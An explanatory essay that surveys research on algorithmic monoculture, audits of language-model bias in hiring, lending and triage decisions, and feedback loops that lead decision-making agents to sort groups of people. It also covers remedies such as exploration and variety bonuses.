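Sharing a model can reduce the quality of hiring even when the model is better than the judgment it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyzes two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each can use its own judgment or a more accurate ranking available to both. Suppose that with their own judgment, both firms hire someone worth 56 points on average. If one switches to the shared ranking, its average rises to 59 and the other's falls to 54. The other firm then switches too, because that raises its average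 to 55, but this leaves both firms at 55, below the 56 they started with.

The firms lose because the one that hires second has to take the next name on the same list, with the same errors. If it judged candidates independently, it would reassess everyone who was left. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this loss can occur under fairly general conditions. Their model includes no groups or false beliefs, so the loss comes on top of any discrimination.

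*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related model of hiring and concludes that shared advice does not seem to threaten overall welfare seriously. Welfare here means the total value of the people hired, so the result does not account for the harm to an applicant whom every employer rejects.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 4 million real applications to 156 employers to find applicants whom screening models had recommended against for every position they sought. All the employers used pymetrics, which scores applicants on how they play online games. It built its scoring models from the game results of each client's current employees. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten. The models recommended against 42% of applications on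 average, so if the ten decisions had been independent, fewer than one applicant in a thousand would have been rejected for all ten.

Part of the explanation is that some employers used the same scoring model. More often the models were different, but pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them when the applicant applied for another job. In terms of Phelps's formula, the employers shared the noise in the signal. An applicant who played badly one afternoon was judged on those results by every pymetrics client they applied to for most of a year.

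For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment that had sent 83,000 fictitious résumés to 108 large US firms. The share of applicants rejected by every firm matched what independent decisions would produce. This contrast probably overstates the effect of sharing a vendor, because the experimenters made their résumés about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and careful employers would all reject someone plainly unsuited to the work even if they didn't share a vendor.

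In a simulation, Bommasani and colleagues scored 939 real applicants with 495 of the company's models, and each applicant got a positive recommendation from at least 52 of them. But applicants would have to apply for 25 positions of the kind that similar applicants seek to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

Employers who use different language models may not escape the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated firms that each picked a language model at random to rank the same résumés for the same job description. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants were rejected by every firm. If each firm had instead accepted a random quarter of applicants, the figure would have been about 0.3%, though this calculation does not account for the résumés that were no doubt a poor fit for the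 job. Rejection by every firm was somewhat more common when the firms all used models from one company.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) discusses an argument by the philosopher Kathleen Creel that people whom a shared system excludes everywhere could reasonably object to it. The objection holds only if an alternative that imposes little burden would reduce such exclusion rather than shift it to other people. More varied judgments might reduce it, since an applicant whom one employer underrates would have a real chance with the next.

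To profit from a shared model's mistake about group B, a firm needs its own evidence, such as records of how its past hires from B performed and a scoring model fitted to those records. That costs more than renting the model its competitors use, and a firm that has always followed the shared model's advice may have very few hires from B to learn from.

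## What audits of AI decisions in hiring, lending and triage have found

When many employers use the same few models, a preference in one model can affect hiring across much of the labor market. Researchers who audit language models disagree about which groups the models favor. Most recent hiring audits find small advantages for women and Black candidates. But several older models estimate higher salaries for men, and some small models offer worse loans when an application suggests that the applicant belongs to a minority group.

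### Choosing between two candidates

Wang and colleagues, who compared models with and without post-training, ran the broadest of these audits, covering 29 models and 177 occupations that account for nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 artificial candidates from public labor-market data and gave each a résumé that stated their sex, race and disability status near the top. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates with different qualifications. The researchers had numerical values for every candidate's education, experience and skills, so they could use a regression to separate the weight a model gave to qualifications from the weight it gave to group membership.

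The 20 post-trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical white candidates. They chose disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical candidates without a disability. These percentages are ratios, so 13% means that a woman would be chosen over an otherwise identical man about 53 times in 100. Being a woman raised a candidate's chances about as much as one extra year of education, but less than three extra months of work experience. All 20 models favored women and 18 favored Black candidates, while some models favored disabled candidates and others disfavored them.

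For comparison with people, Wang and colleagues used an analysis of 169 correspondence experiments on employers in several countries.

| Group | Positive responses from human employers | Choices by post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 4% more | 13% more |
| Black candidates, compared with white | 32% fewer | 9% more |
| Disabled candidates, compared with others | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |

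(The figure for Black candidates is 9% here because this comparison averages the results model by model.)

The estimate of racial discrimination by human employers depends on which experiments it includes. US experiments alone suggest that Black applicants get about 27% fewer positive responses, while the experiment that sent 83,000 résumés to large US firms suggests about 9% fewer. Employers also usually had to guess an applicant's race from a name and could reject everyone, while the models were given it in a label and had to choose one of two candidates. The comparison is therefore better evidence that employers and models differ in the direction of racial discrimination than of how much they differ in its size.

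### What post-training adds

In an earlier audit, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate applications for teaching jobs in a large US school district. These models also slightly favored women and non-white candidates, and the researchers suspected post-training was the reason.

Wang and colleagues' study of ten matched pairs of models supports this suspicion, since most of the effect of sex, race and disability appeared only after post-training.

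But post-training also increased the weight on qualifications. Dividing the study's estimates by the weight on a year of education shows how much group membership mattered relative to education. Being a woman was worth 1.2 years of education before post-training and 1.3 years afterwards. Being Black was worth 0.9 years before and 1.0 afterwards, while the penalty for being disabled fell from 1.6 years to 0.9. Post-training therefore made group membership decide more choices between equally qualified candidates, but relative to education it made sex and race only slightly more important and disability less important.

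### When the résumé lacks work experience

Candidates' general skills appeared only in the descriptions of their past jobs, so when a résumé listed no work experience, the models had to decide without knowing those skills. For these résumés, post-training introduced an extra penalty for women, Black candidates and disabled candidates. Wang and colleagues liken this penalty to statistical discrimination, in which a decision-maker uses a low group average in place of the missing evidence.

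Post-trained models also rewarded skill more in the disadvantaged groups. Among candidates without a disability, an increase of one standard deviation in general skills raised the odds of being chosen by about 21% for a white man and about 38% for a white woman. Some human evaluators similarly infer more ability from the same credentials when a candidate's group faces obstacles.

These results only partly match statistical discrimination. Across all 20 post-trained models, the extra penalty for Black candidates without work experience was about 2%, which could be due to chance. Women without work experience had an advantage of about 10%, compared with 15% for women with it. If the models treated women as less skilled on average, that advantage should have become a penalty when the résumé showed no work experience. Either the models give women a bonus regardless of what the résumé contains,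 or they act as though women are better at something it does not measure.

It is unknown whether these inferences are accurate, because the candidates were artificial and have no job performance to compare with the models' choices. One result fits poorly with accurate inference. The penalty for disabled candidates was about 4% in the occupations with the smallest share of disabled workers and about 9% in those with the largest. An employer who learned from who already does each job would probably penalize disabled candidates less in occupations where more disabled people work.

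### How large a gap chance can produce

When an audit compares several groups, one of them will score lowest even if the model ignores group membership. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) worked out how misleading this can be, after making the mistake themselves in an early draft. They gave models the same profile under six kinds of name, for white, Black and Hispanic men and women. In the draft, they divided the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores by the gap between two runs on an identical file, and took the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as evidence of substantial disparity.

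If a model ignores names but its scores for the same candidate vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 4 points, two runs will differ by 4.5 points on average. The highest and lowest of six runs will differ by 10.1 points on average, because six runs offer more chances of an unusually high or low score. For normally distributed noise, these gaps are 1.13 and 2.53 standard deviations, so the second is always about 2.25 times the first. Nearly all of the apparent disparity in the draft came from comparing six runs with two.

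Morla and colleagues made the correction by comparing the spread across six names with the spread across six repeated runs. The typical ratio of the first to the second fell to 0.88, so changing the name usually produced no more spread than repeating the run.

A small bias could still put the same group last repeatedly without widening the spread. To check for such a bias, they shuffled the name labels within each profile 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled groups' average scores were as far apart as the real groups'. They applied this test to 34 combinations of model, task and prompt, drawn from 7,909 decisions by three Anthropic models and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta.

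Four combinations showed an ordering that chance could not easily explain, even after correcting for the number of tests. All four were in hiring, and white men's names scored lowest in each. The highest and lowest groups were 1.4 to 2.7 points apart on a 100-point scale, but a small difference can matter near a cutoff. In one of the four, Claude Sonnet advanced 50% of candidates with white men's names and 65% of those with Black women's names.

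The evidence that some ordering of the groups exists is stronger than the evidence for which groups rank higher. Each group had only five names, so one name that happened to score low could pull its group down. In one combination that narrowly missed statistical significance, Black men's names came last, and the gap between the highest and lowest groups was 4.5 points.

No ordering held up in lending or triage. Those tests used twelve profiles each, two models and five-point scales, so they could easily have missed a small effect. The benchmark also tests less of an agent's work than its name suggests, because each decision was a single model call and no tools ran. Some prompts did ask the model to reason first, to simulate a debate between an advocate and a skeptic, or to state whether it needed more information. But the results don't show what happens when an agent searches, stores notes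 and then decides.

### Higher salaries for men

*Before a Human Reads the Name* found that five older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimated higher salaries for men than for women. The researchers made male and female versions of 2,484 realistic résumés without names. Each model estimated a salary for every version twice, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%, or $756 to $2,715 a year.

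The male and female versions differed in wording as well as in names and pronouns. A male version might call the candidate "decisive" where the female version used "empathetic". The researchers tested the two kinds of cue separately on 300 résumés with four of the models. With the wording fixed, a male name and pronouns raised the estimate in the ordinary recruiter role by 1.2% to 1.5% in three models. In the senior expert role, they raised it in only one. Masculine wording raised the estimate in all four models and both roles. Much of the gap may therefore come from differences in how people describe men and women, which can also appear in real résumés.

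A higher salary estimate for men can be consistent with a preference for interviewing women. If men earn more than women in comparable jobs, a model that predicts pay accurately will give a higher figure for a man even if it rates the woman as the better candidate. The study did not test this explanation. If it is right, an employer who based offers on the estimates would perpetuate the existing pay gap.

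### Higher rates and more denials for minority borrowers

*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* tested five open models from 2024 on 197 simulated mortgage applicants. In one version, the file stated the applicant's race. In another, the only hint of race was a degree from either Howard, a historically Black university, or Brigham Young University, where less than 1% of students are Black. The table gives the extra interest for the Black applicant or the Howard graduate, in hundredths of a percentage point.

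| Model | Race stated, full file | College and credit score only | College, full file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 42 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32 | 1 | 16 |
| Mistral 7B | 14 | 27 | 1 |
| Command R | 23 | −13 | 12 |
| Command R+ | 16 | 24 | 12 |

On the average loan of $285,000, an interest rate gap of 12 basis points (0.12 percentage points) would cost about $340 in the first year. For comparison, one study of actual US mortgages found a racial gap of 13 basis points, or 6.5 after accounting for applicants' finances.

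Adding income, debts and loan size should have shrunk the gap if a model used the college only to fill in missing information. The gap shrank in three models, but it grew in Llama 3.1 70B and reversed in Command R, from favoring Howard graduates to favoring Brigham Young graduates. Nearly all Brigham Young students belong to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, so the models may have been responding to religion as well as race.

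*Hidden in the Reasons* found much larger gaps. Its loan files gave the minority share of the applicant's neighborhood as a number. In New York, Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of applications when the neighborhood was mostly Hispanic and 34.0% of the same applications when it was mostly white. Mistral 7B's denial rates hardly changed, but when it denied both versions of an application, it tended to list more reasons for the minority-neighborhood version, which gives an applicant more to fix before reapplying.

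Real lenders had rejected every application in that study. A small influence can most easily change the decision in a doubtful case, so the gap may be smaller among ordinary applicants. The paired neighborhoods could also differ slightly in income, which might explain a little of the effect.

### Thin evidence on triage

In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) asked 20 models to choose between a man and a woman for benefits such as a promotion, a mortgage or medical treatment. The models chose the woman in 56.4% of cases. The only two benefits without a significant difference were priority in triage and an organ transplant.

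Morla and colleagues mention another benchmark, EQUITRIAGE, which swaps the patient's gender in cases based on real emergency-department records and does find differences. Sex can be directly relevant to a diagnosis, so a changed priority is not necessarily a mistake. The same is true of a changed choice in Wu and Xiao's test.

### One model, several results

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models candidate profiles for real US job postings and asked for a one-word answer on whether to call the candidate. The profiles came in pairs that differed only in the candidate's name. Llama 3.1 8B, the model that so often denied loans in Hispanic neighborhoods, showed the strongest preference for Black-sounding names.

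| Decision by Llama 3.1 8B | Cue | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to call a candidate | Name | 3.0 points more calls for Black-sounding names | Gao and colleagues |
| Score out of 100 for a job | Name | White men's names lowest, groups at most 1.4 points apart | Morla and colleagues |
| Loan approval and price | Name | No consistent order | Morla and colleagues |
| Mortgage rate, full file | College | 0.04 points higher for Howard graduates | *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* |
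| Mortgage approval | Minority share of neighborhood | Up to 20.6 points more denials | *Hidden in the Reasons* |

The researchers' settings varied, but this model is hard to describe as simply biased for or against a group. Even within lending, the result ranges from zero to 20 points, depending on what the file contains.

Cues for the same group can carry different information. A neighborhood's minority share appears among the financial facts, so a model may treat it as a measure of risk, but it can easily ignore a name. Names also suggest social class. In Rozado's experiment, removing the stated gender but leaving the names reduced the share of women chosen from 56.4% to 54.1%, and removing the stated ethnicity eliminated a very small disadvantage for white candidates. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a test by Tonneau and colleagues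 with 14.8 million prompts, in which the size and direction of measured bias depended on which cue was used to indicate the same group.

A model may also miss the cue. *Before a Human Reads the Name* asked four models to identify a candidate's group. They recognized the white versions as white only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they could not tell.

### Rating one candidate or comparing several

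Rozado cites earlier work in which models preferred women when comparing two résumés but rated men and women almost equally when scoring résumés one at a time. In a benchmark on charitable aid, models favored minority applicants when rating them individually but penalized some of them when ranking applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested for the same reversal in hiring, lending and triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, using AgentFairBench's profiles with different names.

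The researchers found no reversal, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Black names had an advantage of about 0.05 points on a five-point rating scale, roughly half the effect in the aid study. In hiring, the researchers could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one in the aid study, but their lending and triage tests were too imprecise to do so.

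The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as their names. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the candidate listed first gained about 0.11 positions. The models Rozado tested chose the first candidate in 57.2% of cases, a slightly larger effect than their preference for women. An auditor can stop this from distorting the average by varying the order, as Wang and colleagues did.

Forcing a model to choose between identical candidates can create a misleading difference between groups. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), seven of nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time when the prompt allowed one. When it did not, they overwhelmingly picked whoever came first. In one forced-choice comparison, candidates from minority groups appeared to succeed only 39% as often as those with an Anglo background, but the difference disappeared when the researchers allowed ties.

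Errors in building the test can also produce a false gap. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded some of their prompts, Black names appeared to lose 0.32 points, but the two groups had received different applications. When the researchers compared comparable applications, the loss was 0.01 points.

### What the model has to decide

The measured bias can change direction within a single experiment, depending on the outcome checked. In a test that gave Mistral 7B only an applicant's stated race and credit score, the model offered Black applicants with low scores higher interest rates than white applicants with the same scores, but it was also more confident about approving them. An auditor who checked only approvals would have concluded that the model favored Black applicants.

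The models Rozado tested preferred women for promotions and mortgages but treated men and women almost alike when choosing whom to lay off or evict, picking the man in 51.3% of cases. According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), inclusive language in a job advertisement led models to favor non-white candidates, while language about "cultural fit" led them to penalize the same groups. Two employers using the same model could therefore get opposite results depending on how they word their advertisements.

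### Older and newer models

Hiring audits conflict partly because they tested models of different ages. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5, from 2023, called candidates with white-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. The 13 later models either showed no clear difference or favored Black-sounding names by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Among OpenAI's later models, GPT-4o-mini favored Black-sounding names by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed almost no difference. GPT-3.5 also favored men, while most later models favored women.

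This sequence is consistent with developers first overcorrecting and then moving toward neutrality, as are Vohra and Ravikiran's results for newer models. But GPT-3.5 is the only model from 2023 in the comparison, so the contrast between old and new models depends entirely on it. Model size may also matter, since Llama 3.3 70B showed almost none of the racial preference of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Model age doesn't explain the lending results either, because the models that charged minority applicants more or denied them more often came out after GPT-3.5.

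### Realistic files

Many audits use profiles that are shorter and tidier than real applications. Adding detail can reveal a bias or reduce one. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* reports gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, favoring Black and female candidates, after researchers added realistic context to simple prompts with instructions not to discriminate.

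Simple profiles also make it easy for a model to recognize a test. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models one profile under four names and later asked what the request was for. The models' answers identified it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, but only 2% of the time when the candidates also differed in quality. The models tied the identical candidates in every case, even when only a hobby distinguished them, so ranking identical files could not show whether the models had a preference.

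## When the agent learns only about the people it chooses

Most audits test one decision at a time. An agent that treats two groups alike on its first application can still treat them differently by its fortieth, because it learns from the results of its earlier choices and sees results only for the people it chose.

A lender finds out whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Researchers call outcome data like this selective labels. The lender eventually sees its mistaken approvals as defaults, but it can't tell a mistaken rejection from a correct one. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in hiring and policing, where models retrain on data that their own decisions have filtered. Triage is partly different because a hospital usually sees what happens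 to everyone in its waiting room, but it still gets scan results only for the patients it scans.

A lender's decisions can also change the data about the people it accepts. Pagan and colleagues give the example of a lender that charges a risky-looking borrower a higher rate, which makes default more likely and so seems to confirm the prediction. They also note that a borrower who repays gets a better credit score. An applicant the lender refuses can't improve their score this way, so someone refused for having little credit history can continue to have little.

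### Two identical groups

Suppose 70% of people in each of two groups, A and B, would succeed at a job. An agent hires one person from each group, then always hires from the group with the higher success rate. The chance that A's first hire succeeds and B's fails is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, and the reverse is equally likely. So in 42% of runs, one group starts with a success rate of 100% and the other with 0%. The first group's rate will drift down toward 70%, but it can never fall to zero because it includes one success, so the agent never hires from the second group again.

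The other 58% of runs end the same way, but later. If both first hires fail, the agent settles on whichever group has a success first. If both succeed, the agent may switch between the groups for a while, until one group's record falls to a level that the other's never drops to again.

The agent's success rate doesn't fall, since 70% of its hires succeed whichever group it hires from. An operator who monitors only that rate would see nothing wrong, although half the applicants no longer have any chance of a job.

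The agent can also stop hiring from the better group. If 80% of B would succeed, the first hire from A still succeeds and the first from B fails in 14% of runs. Every later hire then comes from A, with a 70% chance of success instead of 80%, and the agent collects no evidence that could reveal the loss.

### Discrimination as failed learning

Employers who overrate a group tend to correct their mistake, because they hire more of its members and see them fall short of expectations. Employers who have a bad experience with a group hire fewer of its members and learn less about them, so their low opinion lasts. Louis-Pierre Lepage built a theory of discrimination on this asymmetry in *Experience-Based Discrimination* (2024). In his theory, too many employers end up underrating the group, even if they are unbiased at the start.

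*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models a market in which firms must learn how applicants' characteristics relate to skill in each group, but each firm simply hires whoever looks best today. Firms have less data on a minority, so their estimates for it are less reliable. If an estimate is too low by chance, firms stop hiring the minority workers who would correct it. Even a slight imbalance in group size often leads firms to underestimate the minority for a long time. Komiyama and Noda propose a hiring subsidy or the Rooney Rule, which requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate. Both measures can be temporary because the problem is a lack of data.

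Information about individuals makes complete lock-in less likely. The employer who thought group B averaged 38, when it averaged 44, still hired anyone from B who scored at least 72, or about 24 of every 1,000 applicants. Those 24 would be 3 points more skilled on average than the employer predicted. An employer who compared predictions with results could discover the mistake without making any trial hires, although 24 people are barely enough to distinguish a 3-point error from luck.

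In policing, a similar loop can direct too much attention to a group. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign and colleagues model patrols with an urn of colored balls. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the neighborhood it stands for, and put in another ball of that color if they find a crime. If the urn starts with one ball for each of two neighborhoods with equal crime, each neighborhood's long-run share of patrols is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so in half of all runs one neighborhood gets more than three-quarters of the patrols. If one neighborhood has slightly more crime, it eventually gets nearly all of them.

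The police in this model err by counting the crimes they find without allowing for how often they looked. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by adding balls less often for the neighborhood that gets more patrols. If 80% of the balls represent one neighborhood, the police add a ball for one in five of the crimes they find there and four in five of those they find in the other. Patrols then settle in proportion to crime. A lender that compares default rates instead of numbers of defaults avoids this error, but it can still abandon a neighborhood after one bad loan.

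### Forty hires from four invented groups

Language models already associate real groups with particular jobs, which makes it hard to tell whether an agent has learned a bias from its own decisions. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, avoided this problem by inventing four groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. Each model played a hiring consultant in a fictional city and filled 40 vacancies one at a time. For every vacancy, it chose among four applicants, one from each group, and then learned whether the hire had succeeded. It earned a point for each success. The researchers did not tell the models that every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job.

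The jobs fell into four classes, based on how warm and how competent people generally consider the workers. For example, people see doctors as warm and competent, lawyers as competent but cold, childcare aides as warm but less competent, and janitors as neither warm nor competent. The researchers ran the game 30 times for each combination of model and prompt style, and compared the results with those of 200 people who had played it in an earlier experiment.

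Their main measure, the stratification index, captures how far each group ends up in its own kind of job. For each group, they take the share p of its hires that falls in each of the four classes and calculate the entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

H is 2 when a group's hires are spread evenly over the four classes and 0 when they are all in one. The index is 2 minus the average H, so it runs from 0 (no sorting) to 2 (complete sorting). The last column of the table converts the index into the share of a group's hires that would fall in its most common class if the rest were spread evenly over the other three.

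| Who hired | Stratification index | Equivalent share in one class |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 | 53% |
| People | 0.84 | 76% |
| Leading models, on average | 1.39 | 90% |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 | 98% |

Random assignment scores above zero because each group gets only about ten jobs, which rarely spread evenly. Among the leading models, Qwen 2.5 72B came closest to the human score, with 0.89 when it reasoned before answering. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.79 when it answered directly.

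With a 90% success rate, the first person a model tries in a class of job usually does well. If a Tufa succeeds as a doctor, the model has no strong reason to try an Aima as a teacher. A model that always repeats what worked can therefore sort the groups almost completely into different classes of job and still expect 36 successes in 40, the same as random assignment. In the earlier experiment, people also formed matching opinions, rating some groups as more competent or caring than others.

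### Learned bias or inherited bias

Which jobs each group ended up in depended mostly on what happened within the run. If the models had started with a fixed idea that Tufas make good doctors, Tufas would have become doctors in run after run. The researchers compared where each group ended up in different runs, on a scale where 0 means the same pattern every time. The models averaged 0.52 and people averaged 0.47.

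They repeated the game with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash using real groups (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian) and jobs that people stereotypically associate with each. The models sorted these groups about as strongly as before, but the patterns differed much less between runs, with values of 0.14 to 0.30. In this version, the models seem mostly to have reproduced stereotypes they already had.

As a further check on the invented groups, the researchers gave models one vacancy at a time with no history. Over 400 such choices, the index was between 0.03 and 0.23, which they consider low because random assignment scored 0.25 in the full game. But random choices spread much more evenly over 400 vacancies than over 40, and would score only about 0.02, so some models may have had mild preferences at the start. Claude Sonnet 4 answering directly had the highest index, and its patterns also repeated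 most between runs. Its 0.23 is still far below the 1.79 it reached after learning from results.

Fixed associations can't explain patterns that vary, but a model could produce such patterns by assigning groups to jobs in the order the vacancies appeared and ignoring the results. Models seem to respond to the results, since cutting every applicant's chance of success from 90% to 10% generally reduced the sorting. Llama 4 Maverick's sorting score fell to 0.31 when it reasoned first, but was still 1.23 when it answered directly.

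A model may keep choosing the same option even when it often fails. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had models search for gold on two planets, each of which paid out a quarter of the time. At the lowest randomness setting, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek chose one planet on at least 80 of 100 turns in 90% to 97% of runs, while people split their choices about evenly. After an empty trip, the models switched planets less than 10% of the time. They nearly always started with the planet the prompt mentioned first, so an early success there could decide the rest of the run.

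### Why newer models sorted more

In every model family that Wu and colleagues tested, newer and larger models sorted the groups more. When both models answered directly, the index for Claude Sonnet 4 was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku. The older model's score was close to that of random assignment, which may mean only that it made little use of past results. The researchers suggest that better models infer more precisely from past outcomes, and so settle sooner on whatever has worked.

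Models that did better on BBQ, a benchmark that tests for social bias with separate questions, tended to sort the groups more. A developer that relied on BBQ would therefore have thought the problem was shrinking.

Developers have since replaced the main models in the experiment, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the trend across model generations may not extend to current models. The planet game is a later test, but it used models of a similar age, and its options were not groups of people. It supports the general finding that models settle too early, but not the claim that each generation does so more than the last.

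### Reasoning, randomness and instructions

Asking a model to reason before each choice lowered the index for most leading models in the hiring game, but the drop was often no larger than chance could explain. Models built to reason also had the problem, as o3's result shows. *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes random exploration, choosing unpredictably, from directed exploration, choosing an option because little is known about it. In a game with two options and stable payoffs, reasoning brought models to about the human level of both. In a 300-round game with four options whose payoffs kept changing, much as an employer's applicants change over time, the models still explored less effectively than people.

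Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks among possible answers, adds only random exploration. Wu and colleagues raised it to 1.5 for four models, and the drop in score was statistically significant for only one, Qwen, which still scored 0.91. This may be because a higher temperature weakens a strong preference only slightly. If a model gives the Tufa applicant a 99% chance at a temperature of 1 and splits the rest among the other three, raising the temperature to 1.5 lowers that chance to about 94%. More randomness also leads to worse choices when one option really is better. When one planet gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, Gemini chose the better planet 98% of the time at the lowest temperature setting and 65% at the highest.

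The researchers also tried telling the models to be fair, adding equality and fairness to the values in their instructions, and describing the city as one that values diversity. These changes sometimes helped, but much less than a bonus for variety did. None of them specified what a fair set of 40 hires would look like, and the models still earned points only for successful hires.

### More information about each candidate

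Extra information about candidates helped more. In a version of the game about resettling refugees, the average index was 1.13. Adding each person's age lowered it by 0.43, adding education by 0.59, and adding both by 0.70.

In Phelps's formula, better information reduces the weight on the group because it measures the person's skill. But in this game, age and education were random and unrelated to success. They seem to have helped because the models could attribute the results to them rather than to ethnicity. Hair color and tattoo shape were also unrelated to success, but adding both lowered the index by only 0.42, probably because they seemed less relevant.

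The index measures only sorting by ethnic group, so a lower score could hide new sorting by age or education. An employer who adds fields to a file should check for both, especially age, which is often a protected attribute.

### A bonus for variety

The remedy that worked best changed how the model scored points. The prompt announced an extra payment for variety, which for each hire was:

bonus = 1 / (1 + number of earlier hires from the same group in that class of job)

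Suppose a model has hired one Tufa as a doctor and the hire succeeded. Hiring another Tufa in that class earns 0.5 points for variety and 1 more if the hire succeeds. Hiring the first Aima earns 1 point for variety and 1 more if the hire succeeds. The Aima therefore has the higher expected score unless the model thinks Aimas succeed less than half the time. After three Tufa hires, that threshold falls to 25%. With this bonus, nearly every model apart from Gemini sorted the groups less than random assignment did.

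The bonus can reduce the number of successful hires when groups do differ. Suppose one class of job has ten vacancies, and the groups' success rates are 90%, 85%, 80% and 75%. A manager who knew these rates and maximized the total payment would hire three people from each of the first two groups and two from each of the others. That gives 8.35 successes on average, compared with 9 from hiring only the best group. If one group succeeded 90% of the time and the others 10%, the manager would hire seven people from the first and one from each of the others, for an average of 6.6 successes instead of 9. Wu and colleagues also found that the bonus could reduce success when each group was suited to a different class of job.

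The models had less to lose than a manager who already knew the rates. When the success rates really were 90%, 85%, 80% and 75%, with a different group best at each class, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the best group only 26% of the time after 40 hires. Guessing would give 25%. If they had hired by those answers, about 83% of their hires would have succeeded, roughly what an even split among the groups would achieve. (The task was hard for anyone, since 40 hires spread evenly provide only two or three for each group in each class.)

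The loss also shrinks as the number of hires grows, because the bonus fades. With 1,000 vacancies, the manager in the second example would still hire only one person from each unsuited group, so a bonus of this size would suit a large employer better than a small one. Either employer would be rewarding hires based on group membership, which anti-discrimination law may not allow.

### Hiring as exploration

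An employer can instead have the agent favor groups it has tried less, whichever groups those are. Suppose the agent that hired one person from each of two groups, and saw A's succeed and B's fail, now scores each group by its success rate plus 1/√n, where n is the number of people it has tried from that group, and hires from the group with the higher score. A starts at 2 and B at 1. After 12 hires with a success rate near 70%, A's score is about 0.99, so the agent tries B again. If that person succeeds, B's score rises to 1.21 and the agent tries B once more. Standard versions of this method also increase the bonus slowly as the total number of decisions grows, so that the agent never gives up on a group for good.

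Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman (2020) applied the idea to résumé screening in *Hiring as Exploration*. Their algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty to each applicant's predicted chance of being hired after an interview. Applicants with unusual backgrounds get larger bonuses because the firm has seen fewer people like them. The researchers tested the algorithm on past applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. About 10% of the people the company's recruiters had chosen to interview were Black or Hispanic, compared with about 23% of the algorithm's choices. The algorithm's choices were also more likely to be hired than the recruiters'.

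A conventional algorithm, which picked the applicants with the best predictions, also beat the recruiters on hiring rates but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. In this company, exploration increased diversity while still improving on the recruiters' hiring rates.

The study had its own problem with selective labels, because nobody knew how an applicant would have done in an interview they never got. Li, Raymond and Bergman estimated this by comparing strict and lenient screeners, since lenient screeners interview some borderline applicants whom strict ones would reject. They also measured quality by whether the company hired someone, not by how well the person later worked. If interviewers underrated a group, the algorithm would learn to underrate it too, however much it explored.

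Their bonus has a different purpose from the one in the invented-groups experiment. An uncertainty bonus ends up favoring a minority only where the employer knows less about its members. If an employer has plenty of data showing that two groups are equally good, an uncertainty bonus gives it little reason to keep hiring from both, whereas a variety bonus still does.

### Who should pay for a trial

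Suppose a loan earns a lender $100 if the borrower repays and costs it $500 if the borrower defaults. The lender has little experience of a neighborhood and thinks there is a 25% chance that the default rate there is 10% and a 75% chance that it is 20%. The expected default rate is 17.5%, at which a loan loses $5 on average, so a lender that considers only the next loan will refuse to make it.

Making 100 trial loans would cost an expected $500 and would usually show which rate is right. If the rate is 10%, each later loan earns $40. A lender that could make 1,000 more loans there would have a 25% chance of gaining $40,000, an expected gain of $10,000, so the trial is well worth its cost. A lender that could make only 40 more would expect to gain $400, less than the trial would cost. Even a large lender may hold back if rivals could see the result and take the customers.

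The best argument for a public subsidy or loan guarantee is that part of the benefit of a lender's trials goes to other lenders and to future applicants. A lender large enough to keep most of the benefit should pay for its own trials.

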